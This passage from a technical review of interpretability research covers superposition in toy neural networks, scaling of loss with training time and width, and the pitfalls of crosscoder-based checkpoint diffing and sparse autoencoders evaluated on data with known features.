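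Prieto and colleagues tested the effect of width in a simpler case, with twelve synthetic features whose correlations followed a circle. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network placed them on a circle, just as a linear network would. With six to ten dimensions it formed antipodal pairs instead, and with twelve each feature had its own dimension. In the word data, the months became nearly perpendicular at a width where the first ten Roman numerals were still in an ordered arrangement. Each width is a separate, fully trained network, so this comparison does not show which group forms first during training.

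Feature dimensionality is misleading for such arrangements because it counts every overlap as harmful. Each month on the two-dimensional circle has D = 1/6, whether the months are correlated or independent. The linear theory suggests that the circle's two components should grow first, because they account for the most variance, and that the differences between individual months should follow if there is room. A researcher with only the final weights might instead conclude that the months formed late and got the leftover space, or that the network learned each month separately and then moved them into a circle. The 2022 run with two correlated sets started with a linear stage like the one the theory describes. Prieto and colleagues compared finished networks, so they did not test the order for words.

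A word can appear in a sensible cluster even if the network has not learned that word. Words for which the network explained less than 30 percent of the variance still formed meaningful clusters. The network lacked room to represent most of them individually, but it placed them near related words by using the components they shared. A researcher who found "chemistry" beside "biology" might count two features where the network had mostly learned one, something like "this text is about science".

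A circle may also come from the calculation a network performs rather than from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so no two numbers occurred together more than any others. The numbers still formed circles. To do the addition, the network represents the sine and cosine of angles assigned to each number, and plotting these two values gives a circle. Accuracy was 94 percent when the researchers kept only the directions for these values, and it fell to 3 percent when they removed only those directions. The circle of months, by contrast, comes from words that appear together. To tell the two kinds apart, Prieto and colleagues recommend checking whether a circle's features occur together in the data.

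## Toy models with thousands of features, 2025 and 2026

The networks that jumped between polygons had five or six equally frequent features in two or three dimensions. A language model has far more features, and some occur thousands of times more often than others. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built toy models closer to those conditions, with 1,000 features or more and frequencies that fall steeply from the most common feature to the rarest. The loss in these models mostly falls smoothly. Whether the features form one after another or together seems to depend on whether they have to share dimensions, though the design of the main experiment on this question determines much of the answer.

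### Which features get a whole dimension

When features differ in importance, the network does best by dividing its dimensions unequally among them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) works out the best division. What the paper calls capacity is the feature dimensionality D, which sums to at most m over all features.

The marginal value of capacity for feature i is how much the loss falls when we give that feature slightly more. In the best division, this value is the same for all features that share dimensions, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if even the first increment is worth less than this common value, and a whole dimension if even the last increment is worth more. Sharing therefore requires diminishing returns. If each increment is worth more than the one before,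 it is best to give some features a whole dimension and the others none.

Scherlis and colleagues solved one model exactly. Its m neurons square their inputs, and the network has to compute the single number Σᵢ Iᵢxᵢ², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|Wᵢ|² − Iᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here κ is the *kurtosis*, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. With the best length for each direction, the marginal value of capacity is

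2 [ (κ − 1) Iᵢ / ((κ − 3) Dᵢ + 2) ]²

If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with Dᵢ, so returns diminish and features of intermediate importance share dimensions. If κ is below 3, returns increase, and the m most important features get one dimension each.

Sparsity raises the kurtosis, κ. For a feature that is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero, κ = 9/(5(1−S)), which exceeds 3 when S is above 0.4. At S = 0.9, κ is 18, and the first small fraction of a dimension is worth about 72 times as much as the last.

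For example, suppose importance falls as 1/i down the list, S is 0.9 for every feature, and the network has 100 dimensions. By the formula, about 41 features each get their own dimension, the next 310 or so share the other 59 dimensions, and the rest get none, however long the list is.

The marginal-value rule applies to many models, but the threshold of 3 comes from this quadratic model. In the ReLU toy model, Scherlis and colleagues found that a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities and importances, presumably because the feature was in an antipodal pair. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. One reason is that the ReLU model splits its features into small separate blocks, and the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number, so it can't divide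 its dimensions as freely as the quadratic model can.

### Learning in order of frequency

The capacity account describes the best possible network, which training may not reach, and it doesn't predict the order in which features are learned. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* studies that order using n = 1,024 features, of which one is active per input on average. Feature i is active with a probability proportional to i^(−a), so a sets how quickly frequency falls down the list. When a feature is active, its value is uniform between 0 and 1. A fixed "teacher" multiplies feature i by i^(−b), and the network, or "student", learns to reproduce the result, so b (which is not the bias here) sets how quickly importance falls.

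Without a bottleneck, the student has one hidden dimension per feature and no ReLU or bias. It is a single matrix B, which starts near zero, and each diagonal entry of B learns one feature. With only one trained matrix there are no plateaus like those in the linear-network staircase. Each entry approaches its target exponentially, at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the loss is approximately

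L(t) = (1/6) Σᵢ i^(−(a+2b)) exp(−(2/3) t i^(−a))

The first factor, the feature's frequency times its squared importance, is the feature's share of the loss at the start. The exponential is the fraction of that share left at time t.

Frequent features come first, so there is a moving boundary between learned and unlearned features. The loss follows from this boundary in three steps:

1. Feature i is mostly learned once t·i^(−a) reaches about 1, which puts the boundary at i_c ∝ t^(1/a).
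2. Features beyond the boundary still contribute nearly all of their starting loss. Adding up i^(−(a+2b)) from i_c onwards gives a total proportional to i_c^(1−a−2b).
3. Substituting the position of the boundary gives L ∝ t^(−α), with α = (a + 2b − 1)/a.

The derivation needs a + 2b > 1 and a boundary far from both ends of the list. Frequency alone sets the speed of the boundary, while importance affects only how much loss remains beyond it. Across the range of a and b in the experiments, the formula gives these values of α:

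| | a = 1.1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| b = 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| b = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a = 1.1 and b = 0, where α = 0.09, ten times as much training lowers the loss by only about 19 percent. The loss falls this slowly because most of it comes from a long tail of rare features that the boundary has not yet reached.

The formula also assumes infinitely many features, which matters a lot at a = 1.1. When I sum the expression for L(t) over only 1,024 features, the loss falls by a factor of about 2.4 as the boundary moves from feature 10 to feature 100. That move takes about 12.6 times as much training, so the effective exponent is about 0.35.

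The paper's fitted curves match the formula, but the fitted form is a power law plus a constant, and the constant can absorb the missing tail.

Other frequency patterns give other exponents. If frequency falls exponentially down the list, α is about 1. If it falls in a straight line to zero at the end of the list, α is about 2, because few features are very rare. Sums over a finite list gave fitted values of 0.98 and 1.98.

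### Learning together through a bottleneck

With a bottleneck, a matrix W compresses the 1,024 features into m dimensions, an m by m matrix B acts on the compressed values, and the transpose of W expands them again:

y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + bias)

Training changes B and the bias, while W stays fixed at random values with every column rescaled to length 1. The main fits used m = 128, 256 and 512, with fresh data at every step.

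In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly as 1/t. The exponent stayed near 1 at all three widths and for all the tested values of a and b. At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the formula for a network without a bottleneck gives an exponent of only 0.09, and the network with 512 dimensions had a lower loss for a while than the theoretical curve for the one with 1,024. This lead is temporary because a compressed network's loss eventually stops falling, while the uncompressed network's loss can continue towards zero.

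Without a bottleneck, the losses of individual features fall in a wave that moves down the list, and by t = 1,000 the student has learned about 400 of the 1,024 features. With a bottleneck, the losses stay close together as they fall. The weights of B lie along the diagonal without a bottleneck and spread over the whole matrix with one.

The paper attributes this to the random W, which blends common and rare features into every hidden dimension, so no part of B can specialise in the common ones. A simplified calculation without the ReLU and bias supports part of this explanation. When n is much larger than m, every entry of B learns at the same rate, proportional to (n/m)² times the average variance of the features, so the rare features' weak signals no longer slow their learning.

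A single shared rate makes the error shrink exponentially towards its floor, not as 1/t. The paper acknowledges that its linear calculations don't account for the exponent, which appears only with the ReLU and bias, and describes the origin of the 1/t law as "mostly elusive". The evidence for the law is also fairly narrow, since the fits cover only about t = 1,000 to t = 10,000.

The separate loss curves for each feature are the evidence that features form in parallel. An exponent of α = 1 is not enough to show this, because strictly sequential learning also gives α = 1 when b = 0.5, and about 1 when frequencies fall exponentially.

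### Directions that never form

W is fixed in these experiments, so no feature directions form and each column keeps length 1 throughout training. Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so D is about 1/3 for every feature at m = 512 and about 1/9 at m = 128. A plot of D during training, like the one that revealed the jumps in 2022, would show 1,024 flat lines. The network can't rearrange its features into better shapes, so these experiments can't test whether smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps.

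Equal treatment of features is also partly built in. Under the capacity account, common or important features would get more room, but rescaling every column to the same length gives a feature active in one input in a thousand as much room as the most common one. The network learns how to use directions it already has.

The comparison also changes several things at once, because the network with a bottleneck has fewer dimensions, a random W, a ReLU and a bias, and the one without has none of these. Random mixing can't be the whole cause. If m equalled n and W were a random rotation, the linear student would learn the features in the same order as before, because rotating the hidden space doesn't change the course of gradient descent when training starts at zero. The cause must involve the overlap between directions, the ReLU and bias, or some combination.

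An appendix to the paper tests whether the result depends on a fixed W. The researchers made the embedding and the readout trainable, which raised the number of weights from m² to m² + 2nm, and repeated the runs at a = 1.1 and b = 0:

| Width m | α with trainable embeddings |
|---|---|
| 128 | 1.08 ± 0.02 |
| 256 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

The exponent still held when the embeddings were trained, and training them lowered the loss by only about 0.001, when the loss was around 0.01. This is good evidence that the 1/t law is not an artefact of frozen directions, at least for this one choice of frequencies and importances. It is weaker evidence about how the directions behaved, because the reported results are exponents and total losses, and directions that barely moved could give the same total as directions that reorganised completely.

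### From some features to all of them

In the width transition that Guo and colleagues studied, the network does train its feature directions. To count how many of the 10,000 equally frequent features each network represented, they used the ratio

r = (Σᵢ |Wᵢ|²)² / Σᵢ |Wᵢ|⁴

If 3,000 columns have equal length and the others are zero, r is 3,000. In the main experiment, r exceeded m at every width, so even networks that dropped features used superposition.

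The width at which the model represents the last features depends on how much loss comes from dropping a feature and how much comes from keeping it. Let Ē be the mean number of active features per input. Feature values are uniform between 0 and 2, so dropping a feature adds about (4/3)Ē/n to the loss at any width.

Keeping it exposes the network to noise from the other active features. The variance of this noise is about (4/3)Ē/m, because the average squared overlap is close to 1/m. To stop the noise from leaking through the ReLUs of the many silent features, the bias has to sit about √(2 log(n/Ē)) standard deviations below zero. This is 3.3 standard deviations when 50 of 10,000 features are active. Such a bias also distorts the active features, and the resulting cost per feature is about

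(2/3) (Ē²/(nm)) log(n/Ē)

Each additional feature also adds noise to all the others, which doubles its effective cost. Setting twice this cost equal to the cost of dropping the feature gives a critical width of

m* ≈ Ē log(n/Ē)

For Ē = 50 and n = 10,000, Ē log(n/Ē) is about 265. The trained networks represented every feature once their width reached about 350. The prediction is reasonably close, given that the formula is for very large systems and its constant factor depends on how the feature values are distributed. When Guo and colleagues varied Ē, rescaling the width by Ē log(n/Ē) brought the transition points together.

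This result differs from the capacity account for equal features, in which each feature gets m/n of a dimension in the quadratic model with κ above 3, however narrow the network is. In the ReLU model, some equal features get a substantial direction and others get almost none. The pentagon and the two antipodal pairs showed the same behaviour on a small scale, where lengthening a very short direction could raise the loss even though a long one would have lowered it.

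Guo and colleagues started every column at length 1 in a random direction, so each feature had a direction before training began, and the features that a narrow network failed to represent had lost theirs during training. The result therefore concerns which features survive, whereas in networks that start from small weights, like the linear ones, features have to grow and the natural question is which grows first. Since all features were equally frequent, only the random starting directions and random batches could determine which ones survived.

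The dropped features typically ended with negative biases, like the dead features in the 2023 model. Which features survive depends on chance, but the number that survive hardly does. Over ten random seeds, the spread in r/n and in the loss was too small to see on the plots, and training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 changed nothing. In networks with two hidden dimensions, by contrast, different runs ended in different polygons. With thousands of features, random differences between single features seem to average out.

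Guo and colleagues also tried unequal frequencies, mostly with a mild exponent of 0.2, which makes the most common of 10,000 features about five times as frequent as the average. Unequal frequencies raised the critical width and lowered the loss, and wider networks added features roughly in order of frequency. Among the represented features, the more common ones took up a larger share of the hidden space and had shorter directions and less negative biases, since they received less noise. A similar order appears during training without a bottleneck, as the boundary moves down the list, but here it appears across separately trained networks of different widths.

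Distillation, in which a small "student" language model learns to imitate a larger one, provides some related evidence. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) used the capacity account to derive a minimum loss for a student of given width. If the student can hold only a certain number of features and keeps the most important ones, its loss can't fall below the total contribution of those it drops. They found that students below a critical width hit such a floor, which Guo and colleagues cite as consistent with the width transition. The derivation assumes that the student's hidden layer is the main bottleneck and that the student divides its capacity in the best way. It also assumes a hard cutoff, while the toy model shows a continuous change. Sarkar and Deka estimate that this causes an error of about 5 to 15 percent near the boundary.

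### How the loss falls with width

Guo and colleagues found that the loss falls approximately as 1/m above the critical width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) had reported this law a year earlier and proposed that it partly explains why larger language models have lower losses.

In the toy model, the i-th feature appeared with frequency proportional to i^(−a), and the optimizer's weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented only the most common features. A reversed form, which pushed every column of the weight matrix towards length 1, made it represent all of them.

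With little superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. If the network represents the m most frequent features perfectly, the remaining features contribute a total loss proportional to m^(1−a), where a is the exponent of the power law that the feature frequencies follow. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. The same tail sum appears in the theory of training without a bottleneck, where m depends on training time instead of width.

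With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between feature directions. When many directions are spread evenly through m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, and the squared error scales the same way. Feature frequencies then matter much less. Liu and colleagues found losses close to 1/m whether frequency fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly.

The law fails when feature frequencies fall steeply enough. Only about m²/2 directions can have the small, nearly equal overlaps that the argument needs, and features beyond that number overlap more. The total frequency of these extra features is proportional to m^(−2(a−1)). The observed exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(a−1), so it rose above 1 when a exceeded 1.5. Liu and colleagues call this rule an observation and can't derive where the exponent should switch from 1 to 2(a−1).

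To compare the law with real models, they treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and examined the matrix that turns a model's last hidden layer into predictions. They used open models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width of the hidden layer. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, within the range where the toy model's loss falls as 1/m.

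The fit is close, but it doesn't show that overlap causes the fall in loss. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements concern the output matrix and don't identify what controls the loss in the rest of the network. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the part of the loss due to depth shrinks at a similar rate. They couldn't say why language models end up with strong superposition even though nobody trains them with the reversed weight decay.

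Liu and colleagues didn't study how the loss changes over training steps, which they thought would require knowing how the angles between directions evolve. The later experiments avoid that problem by fixing W, which keeps the angles constant. The final loss in those networks fell with width m as m^(−1.30) for widths from 32 to 512. Over that range, the fitted exponent gives about a 37-fold drop in loss, compared with 16-fold for 1/m.

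Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and hypothesize that the exponents are the same for a whole class of models, with data and architecture changing only the coefficients. They note that this still needs full verification. In Guo and colleagues' formula for the loss above the critical width, for example, the loss always falls as 1/m, while the number of active features enters through the coefficient, as Ē² log(n/Ē). If the hypothesis holds, researchers will be able to infer little from the slope of a loss curve about which features a network has learned, and will have to examine the coefficients or the features themselves.

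## How checkpoint diffing works and how it performs when the features are known

Since a language model has no matrix with one labelled column per feature, researchers train a second network, a *crosscoder*, on activations from several saved checkpoints together. The crosscoder produces a list of estimated features and a strength for each one at every checkpoint. *Checkpoint diffing* means comparing those strengths across checkpoints. We can predict some of this method's errors from how it works, and tests on synthetic data with known features have revealed others.

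### From one autoencoder to a crosscoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector a, taken from one layer of a network, in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f has many more entries than a, but the function σ sets most of them to zero on any given input. Each entry fᵢ is the activation of one estimated feature, and column i of W_dec, written dᵢ here, is that feature's direction. Training minimises the difference between â and a, plus a penalty for using many features at once.

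Comparing autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint requires matching their features, because each autoencoder lists its features in an arbitrary order. Matching them by direction can fail even for a feature that never disappears, because the network's directions can rotate during training.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a single list of features for several layers or models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted the idea to training checkpoints. They ran the same text through every checkpoint, so each token gave one activation vector aₜ per checkpoint t. The crosscoder then computes

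f = σ(Σₜ W_enc,ₜ aₜ + b_enc)

âₜ = W_dec,ₜ f + b_dec,ₜ

Each checkpoint has its own encoder weights, but the crosscoder adds their outputs together before applying σ, so there is only one f for all checkpoints. The decoders stay separate. Feature i therefore has one activation on a given token and a different direction dᵢ(t) at each checkpoint. The loss is

Σₜ |aₜ − âₜ|² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ |dᵢ(t)|)

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty (it is not the local learning coefficient) and Ω is a function that grows with its input. The penalty includes the decoder norm |dᵢ(t)| because the crosscoder could otherwise lower it for free, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

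Each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder, so memory and compute grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Ge and colleagues used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, including all 20 from before step 10,000. A jump that begins and ends between two of the chosen checkpoints looks the same as a gradual change over that interval.

### Why the norm should fall to zero

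Suppose the network learns a feature only late in training. The feature still has an activation f at an early checkpoint, because the encoder computes f from the later checkpoints too. If the early decoder vector has length r, it adds something to the reconstruction that is not in the early activations. With f uniform between 0 and 1 when active, this raises the average error by r²/3. The simplest penalty, the *L1 penalty*, where Ω(z) = z, also adds λr/2 to the loss. Both terms are smallest at r = 0, so training should push the early decoder norm to zero.

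The same calculation gives the norm for a feature that is already present but weak. If its true direction has length w, the decoder should minimise (w − r)²/3 + λr/2, and the best length is

r = w − 3λ/4

or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature of length 1 gets a norm of 0.85, and every feature shorter than 0.15 gets a norm of exactly zero. A feature that grows slowly from small weights, as in the linear networks, would therefore seem to appear later and more suddenly than it does.

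The norm can also be positive before the network has learned the feature as a separate one. The word model of Prieto and colleagues placed poorly learned words near related ones. If "chemistry" usually occurs in texts about science, and an early checkpoint represents only science in general, a decoder vector for "chemistry" that points along the science direction lowers the error at that checkpoint, unless another crosscoder feature already accounts for that part of the activation.

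In practice, decoder norms rarely reach zero. Ge and colleagues used a threshold instead of a plain ReLU. A feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its input to σ times its decoder norm at that checkpoint exceeds the threshold. They chose this design to keep features from becoming permanently inactive at some checkpoints, but it also leaves small positive norms on features that are absent.

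For comparing two checkpoints or two models A and B, researchers often use the *relative decoder norm*

R = |dᵢ(A)| / (|dᵢ(A)| + |dᵢ(B)|)

A value near 1 means that the feature belongs to A alone, and 0.5 means that both share it equally. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), another study of checkpoints, combines this measure with an estimate of how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if a feature's activation were set to zero. The decoder norm shows only how strongly a feature is present, and a model can represent a feature without using it.

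### Checking the norms with linear probes

Ge and colleagues tested whether the decoder norm measures anything about the network itself. They used a crosscoder with 6,144 features, trained on Pythia-160M. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts whether the feature is active from that checkpoint's activations alone. A probe should make few errors if the checkpoint represents the feature clearly. They trained the probes on 100 million tokens and compared the probes' errors with the decoder norms.

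The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153, so probes usually recovered a feature more accurately at checkpoints where its decoder norm was high. This is good evidence that the norms reflect something real at each checkpoint, because the probes use one checkpoint at a time and don't use the crosscoder's decoders.

But the crosscoder also supplied the labels, so the check can't show that its features are the network's true features. If a crosscoder feature mixed two real ones, the probes would learn to predict the mixture, and the correlation could be just as strong.

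In a toy model, a feature's norm and its readability can even move in opposite directions. Suppose exactly one feature is active per input, as in the 2023 model. In the square arrangement, a straight cut through the origin perfectly separates a feature from the other three. In the pentagon, each neighbour's direction overlaps the feature's own by 0.309, for directions of length 1. The best straight cut has to exclude the neighbours, so it misses the 31 percent of the feature's activations that have values below 0.309. The probe therefore gets worse from square to pentagon, although the feature's direction gets longer.

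### A perfect crosscoder on toy checkpoints

An idealised calculation (not a published experiment) shows which changes checkpoint diffing could detect in a toy model. Suppose that a crosscoder applied to several checkpoints of the model finds exactly the true features, with fᵢ = xᵢ, and that the sparsity penalty causes no shrinkage. The activation at checkpoint t is the sum of xᵢWᵢ(t), so the best decoder vector for feature i is Wᵢ(t), with norm |Wᵢ(t)|. The table compares these norms with the feature dimensionality D for four changes between checkpoints.

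| Change | Decoder norms | D |
|---|---|---|
| A feature forms in an empty dimension | new feature 0 → 1 | new feature 0 → 1 |
| A new feature forms opposite an old one | new 0 → 1, old stays at 1 | new 0 → 1/2, old 1 → 1/2 |
| Two antipodal pairs exchange partners | all four stay at 1 | all four stay at 1/2 |
| Square becomes pentagon | new 0 → 1.17, old 1 → 1.17 | new 0 → 2/5, old 1/2 → 2/5 |

Newly learned features show up clearly in every case, but an old feature's loss of half its dimension to a newcomer does not.

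The norms don't change when features exchange partners. Suppose that features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions along one line, and features 3 and 4 along another. Later, feature 1 is opposite feature 3, and feature 2 is opposite feature 4. Each feature now gets its interference from a different feature, but both measures have the same values as before. Comparing the angles between different features at each checkpoint is a more reliable test than comparing each feature's direction with its own earlier direction, because rotating the whole hidden space also turns the directions but leaves the angles between them unchanged. In this example, the overlap between features 1 and 2 goes from −1 to 0, and the overlap between features 1 and 3 goes from 0 to −1.

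When the square becomes a pentagon, the old features' norms rise by 17 percent while their share of the hidden space falls by a fifth. The network lengthens these features only to make up for the negative bias that the crowding requires, so their larger norms don't mean that it represents them better.

Even the direction of this change depends on whether the researcher rescales the activations. Ge and colleagues rescaled every checkpoint's activations to the same average length so that no checkpoint would dominate the loss. With n = 6 and one active feature per input, the average length of the hidden activation is 0.333 for the square and 0.488 for the pentagon. After rescaling, an old feature's norm falls by 20 percent instead of rising. The relative decoder norm, with the later checkpoint as A, is 0.54 without rescaling and 0.44 with it. Both values are close enough to 0.5 that the feature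 would count as shared and unchanged.

A similar effect occurred when Ge and colleagues trained a crosscoder on checkpoints of a GPT-2 model. The model's position signals (the part of the activation that encodes where a token is in the text) are very large at the start of training. After rescaling, these signals took up most of the fixed average length at early checkpoints, so the features present from the start looked weaker there than at later checkpoints. A feature's norm can therefore rise because something else in the layer has shrunk.

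Computing D from the decoder vectors, as Ge and colleagues did, has another problem. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder vectors at every checkpoint changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the loss fixes the ratio of a feature's norms across checkpoints but not the ratio between different features' norms. If each feature in an antipodal pair has D = 1/2, halving the first feature's decoder vectors in this way changes the computed values to 0.2 and 0.8. Their sum is still 1, so in this example the total is more reliable than the individual values.

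Because the crosscoder shares activations across checkpoints, its account of an early checkpoint can be cleaner than anything the network could have computed at that stage. Suppose two features are opposite each other at an early checkpoint A and perpendicular at a later checkpoint B. If both are active with equal values, they cancel at A, but the crosscoder can still read them from B and list them as active, with full norms at A.

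### Shared features that look exclusive

The calculations above assume that the crosscoder finds the right features. Much of the research on its errors comes from comparing a base language model with a version fine-tuned for chat. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined features that seemed to exist only in the chat model and identified two ways in which an L1 penalty can produce them wrongly:

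- *Complete Shrinkage*: the base model has the feature more weakly, and the penalty pushes its decoder norm there to zero. This is the case r = 0 in the calculation above.
- *Latent Decoupling*: the base model has the concept, but the crosscoder uses other features to represent it there.

In checkpoint comparisons, the first error would make a feature that forms gradually seem to appear all at once. The second would make an old feature seem new when only the crosscoder's description of it had changed.

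An appendix to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* repeats the check on a crosscoder trained by another group. Of its 16,384 features, 265 looked exclusive to the chat model, 98 looked exclusive to the base model and 14,652 looked shared. When the researchers measured more directly how much each feature was present in the base model, 17.7 percent of the chat-only features fell within the central 95 percent of the range for shared features, though only 1.1 percent fell within the central 50 percent. Some of the chat-only features were therefore hard to distinguish from shared ones, while others were quite different.

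To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch, a fixed number per input on average. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder norm, so the term 3λ/4 in the calculation disappears and weak features can keep their true lengths.

BatchTopK does not remove a second bias, which favours shared features because they improve the reconstruction of both models, while an exclusive feature improves only one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that the exclusive features a crosscoder learns tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. They designated some features as shared from the start, giving them identical decoder vectors in both models and a weaker sparsity penalty. These features are meant to absorb what the models have in common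 and leave the others free to represent differences.

The bias should be stronger with many checkpoints. In a crosscoder trained on 32 of them, a feature that exists only in the last four improves four reconstructions instead of 32. If the crosscoder has too few features to represent everything, a late feature would have to be about eight times as common as a permanent one to be represented, all else equal. This method is therefore most likely to miss the rare features that the toy models without a bottleneck learn last.

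*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addressed the bias with the *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, which divides its features into one block for model A, one for model B and one for both. The decoder vectors of A's block are fixed at zero in model B, and those of B's block are fixed at zero in model A, so training can't turn an exclusive feature into a shared one. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 features most specific to one of the compared models had an average relative norm of 0.888, so their norms in the other model were still about an eighth as large. For checkpoints, this design would need a block for every period in which a feature might exist, and 32 checkpoints have 528 possible unbroken periods.

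*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) targets small, rare changes, such as those from fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic. These changes contribute so little to the reconstruction error that a standard crosscoder uses its few active features for other things. The method adds a second loss that trains the non-shared features to reconstruct the *difference* between the two models' activations on the same input. It also uses text written by each of the two models, which makes the differences larger. On ten fine-tuned models, it found features that changed the fine-tuned behaviour when strengthened or suppressed.

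But the difference between two checkpoints also includes changes to old features. When a square turns into a pentagon, the four old directions lengthen, and they turn by 9 or 27 degrees if they take the shortest route. If all features are equally common, the old ones account for about a third of the squared change in activations. A loss based on differences would therefore pick up old features as well as new ones.

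Crosscoders can also split one lasting feature into several. Ge and colleagues found three crosscoder features that all responded to long stretches of repeated text. Each existed for one unbroken period of training, and the periods did not overlap. On a plot of decoder norms, this looks like two features disappearing and two others forming. The researchers searched crosscoders of different sizes for decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to one of these features. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint, but the total number grew with the size of the crosscoder. They describe such splitting as rare and found it mainly in features that are active on many inputs. They attribute it to slight shifts in a feature's activation pattern during training, which a large enough crosscoder can represent with a separate feature for each version. Searching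 for near-duplicate directions is therefore a sensible check before concluding that a feature disappeared.

### Autoencoders on data with known features

With synthetic data, researchers can compare an autoencoder's features directly with the true ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses two measures for this. One pairs each true direction with at most one learned direction, choosing the pairs that match most closely overall, and averages how closely they match. The other, uniqueness, is the number of different true features that the learned features best match, divided by the number of learned features. If a dictionary has only three learned features and all of them best match the same true feature, uniqueness is 1/3, so the measure would detect the kind of splitting just described.

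Shi and colleagues review several tests of this kind, and the results vary widely. In one, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 features. When all features were equally common, two common designs, including BatchTopK, explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a learned direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When frequencies were very uneven, the same designs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent in the equal-frequency test. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right features, and whether it learns them can depend heavily on its design.

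The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is deliberately harder in one respect, because its autoencoders have only 4,096 features while the data has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Some autoencoders reconstructed the data better by using interference between the true directions, without learning those directions.

Trained networks can also serve as a reference when some of their features are known. Transformers trained on chess moves, for example, have to keep track of the board, whose state the researchers know. Shi and colleagues report that the best autoencoders scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single features match board properties, compared with 0.98 for linear probes trained on the same activations and 0.11 for autoencoders trained on an untrained network. The autoencoders therefore found only part of the board information in the activations.

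An aggregate measure can be accurate even when some individual features are wrong. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measure how many features a layer packs into each neuron. They take each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, compute the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and divide e^H by the number of neurons. Five equally active features in two neurons give 5/2. In toy models, this measure correlated with the true amount of superposition at r = 0.94. It could show that a square had become a pentagon, but not which feature was new, and it would not change if features swapped partners.

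### When autoencoders learn combinations

Autoencoders can also learn combinations of toy features instead of the features themselves. For example, a toy model can store four features, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, in two hidden dimensions. Each input has exactly one x feature and exactly one y feature. The model places the x features at opposite ends of one axis and the y features at opposite ends of the other. In small experiments with this setup, autoencoders with an L1 penalty almost always learned the four diagonals, each of which represents a pair such as x₁ with y₁.

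This happens because the diagonals give a slightly lower penalty with an equally good reconstruction. Suppose an input has x₁ = s and y₁ = t. With one unit-length direction per true feature, the activations add up to s + t. With the diagonals, they add up to √2 times the larger of s and t. If s and t are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, these sums average 1 for the true features and 0.943 for the diagonals.

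For inputs with a single active feature, the true features instead give the lower average loss, 0.5 compared with 0.707 for the diagonals. They give the lower loss overall once more than about 22 percent of inputs contain only one of the four features.

It is debatable whether learning the diagonals is an error. If features always come in pairs, the pairs are a reasonable description of the data, and one can't tell from the activations alone which axes the experimenter had in mind. This is a problem for checkpoint diffing because the description a crosscoder learns depends on how often features occur together, so it may change even when the network's features haven't.

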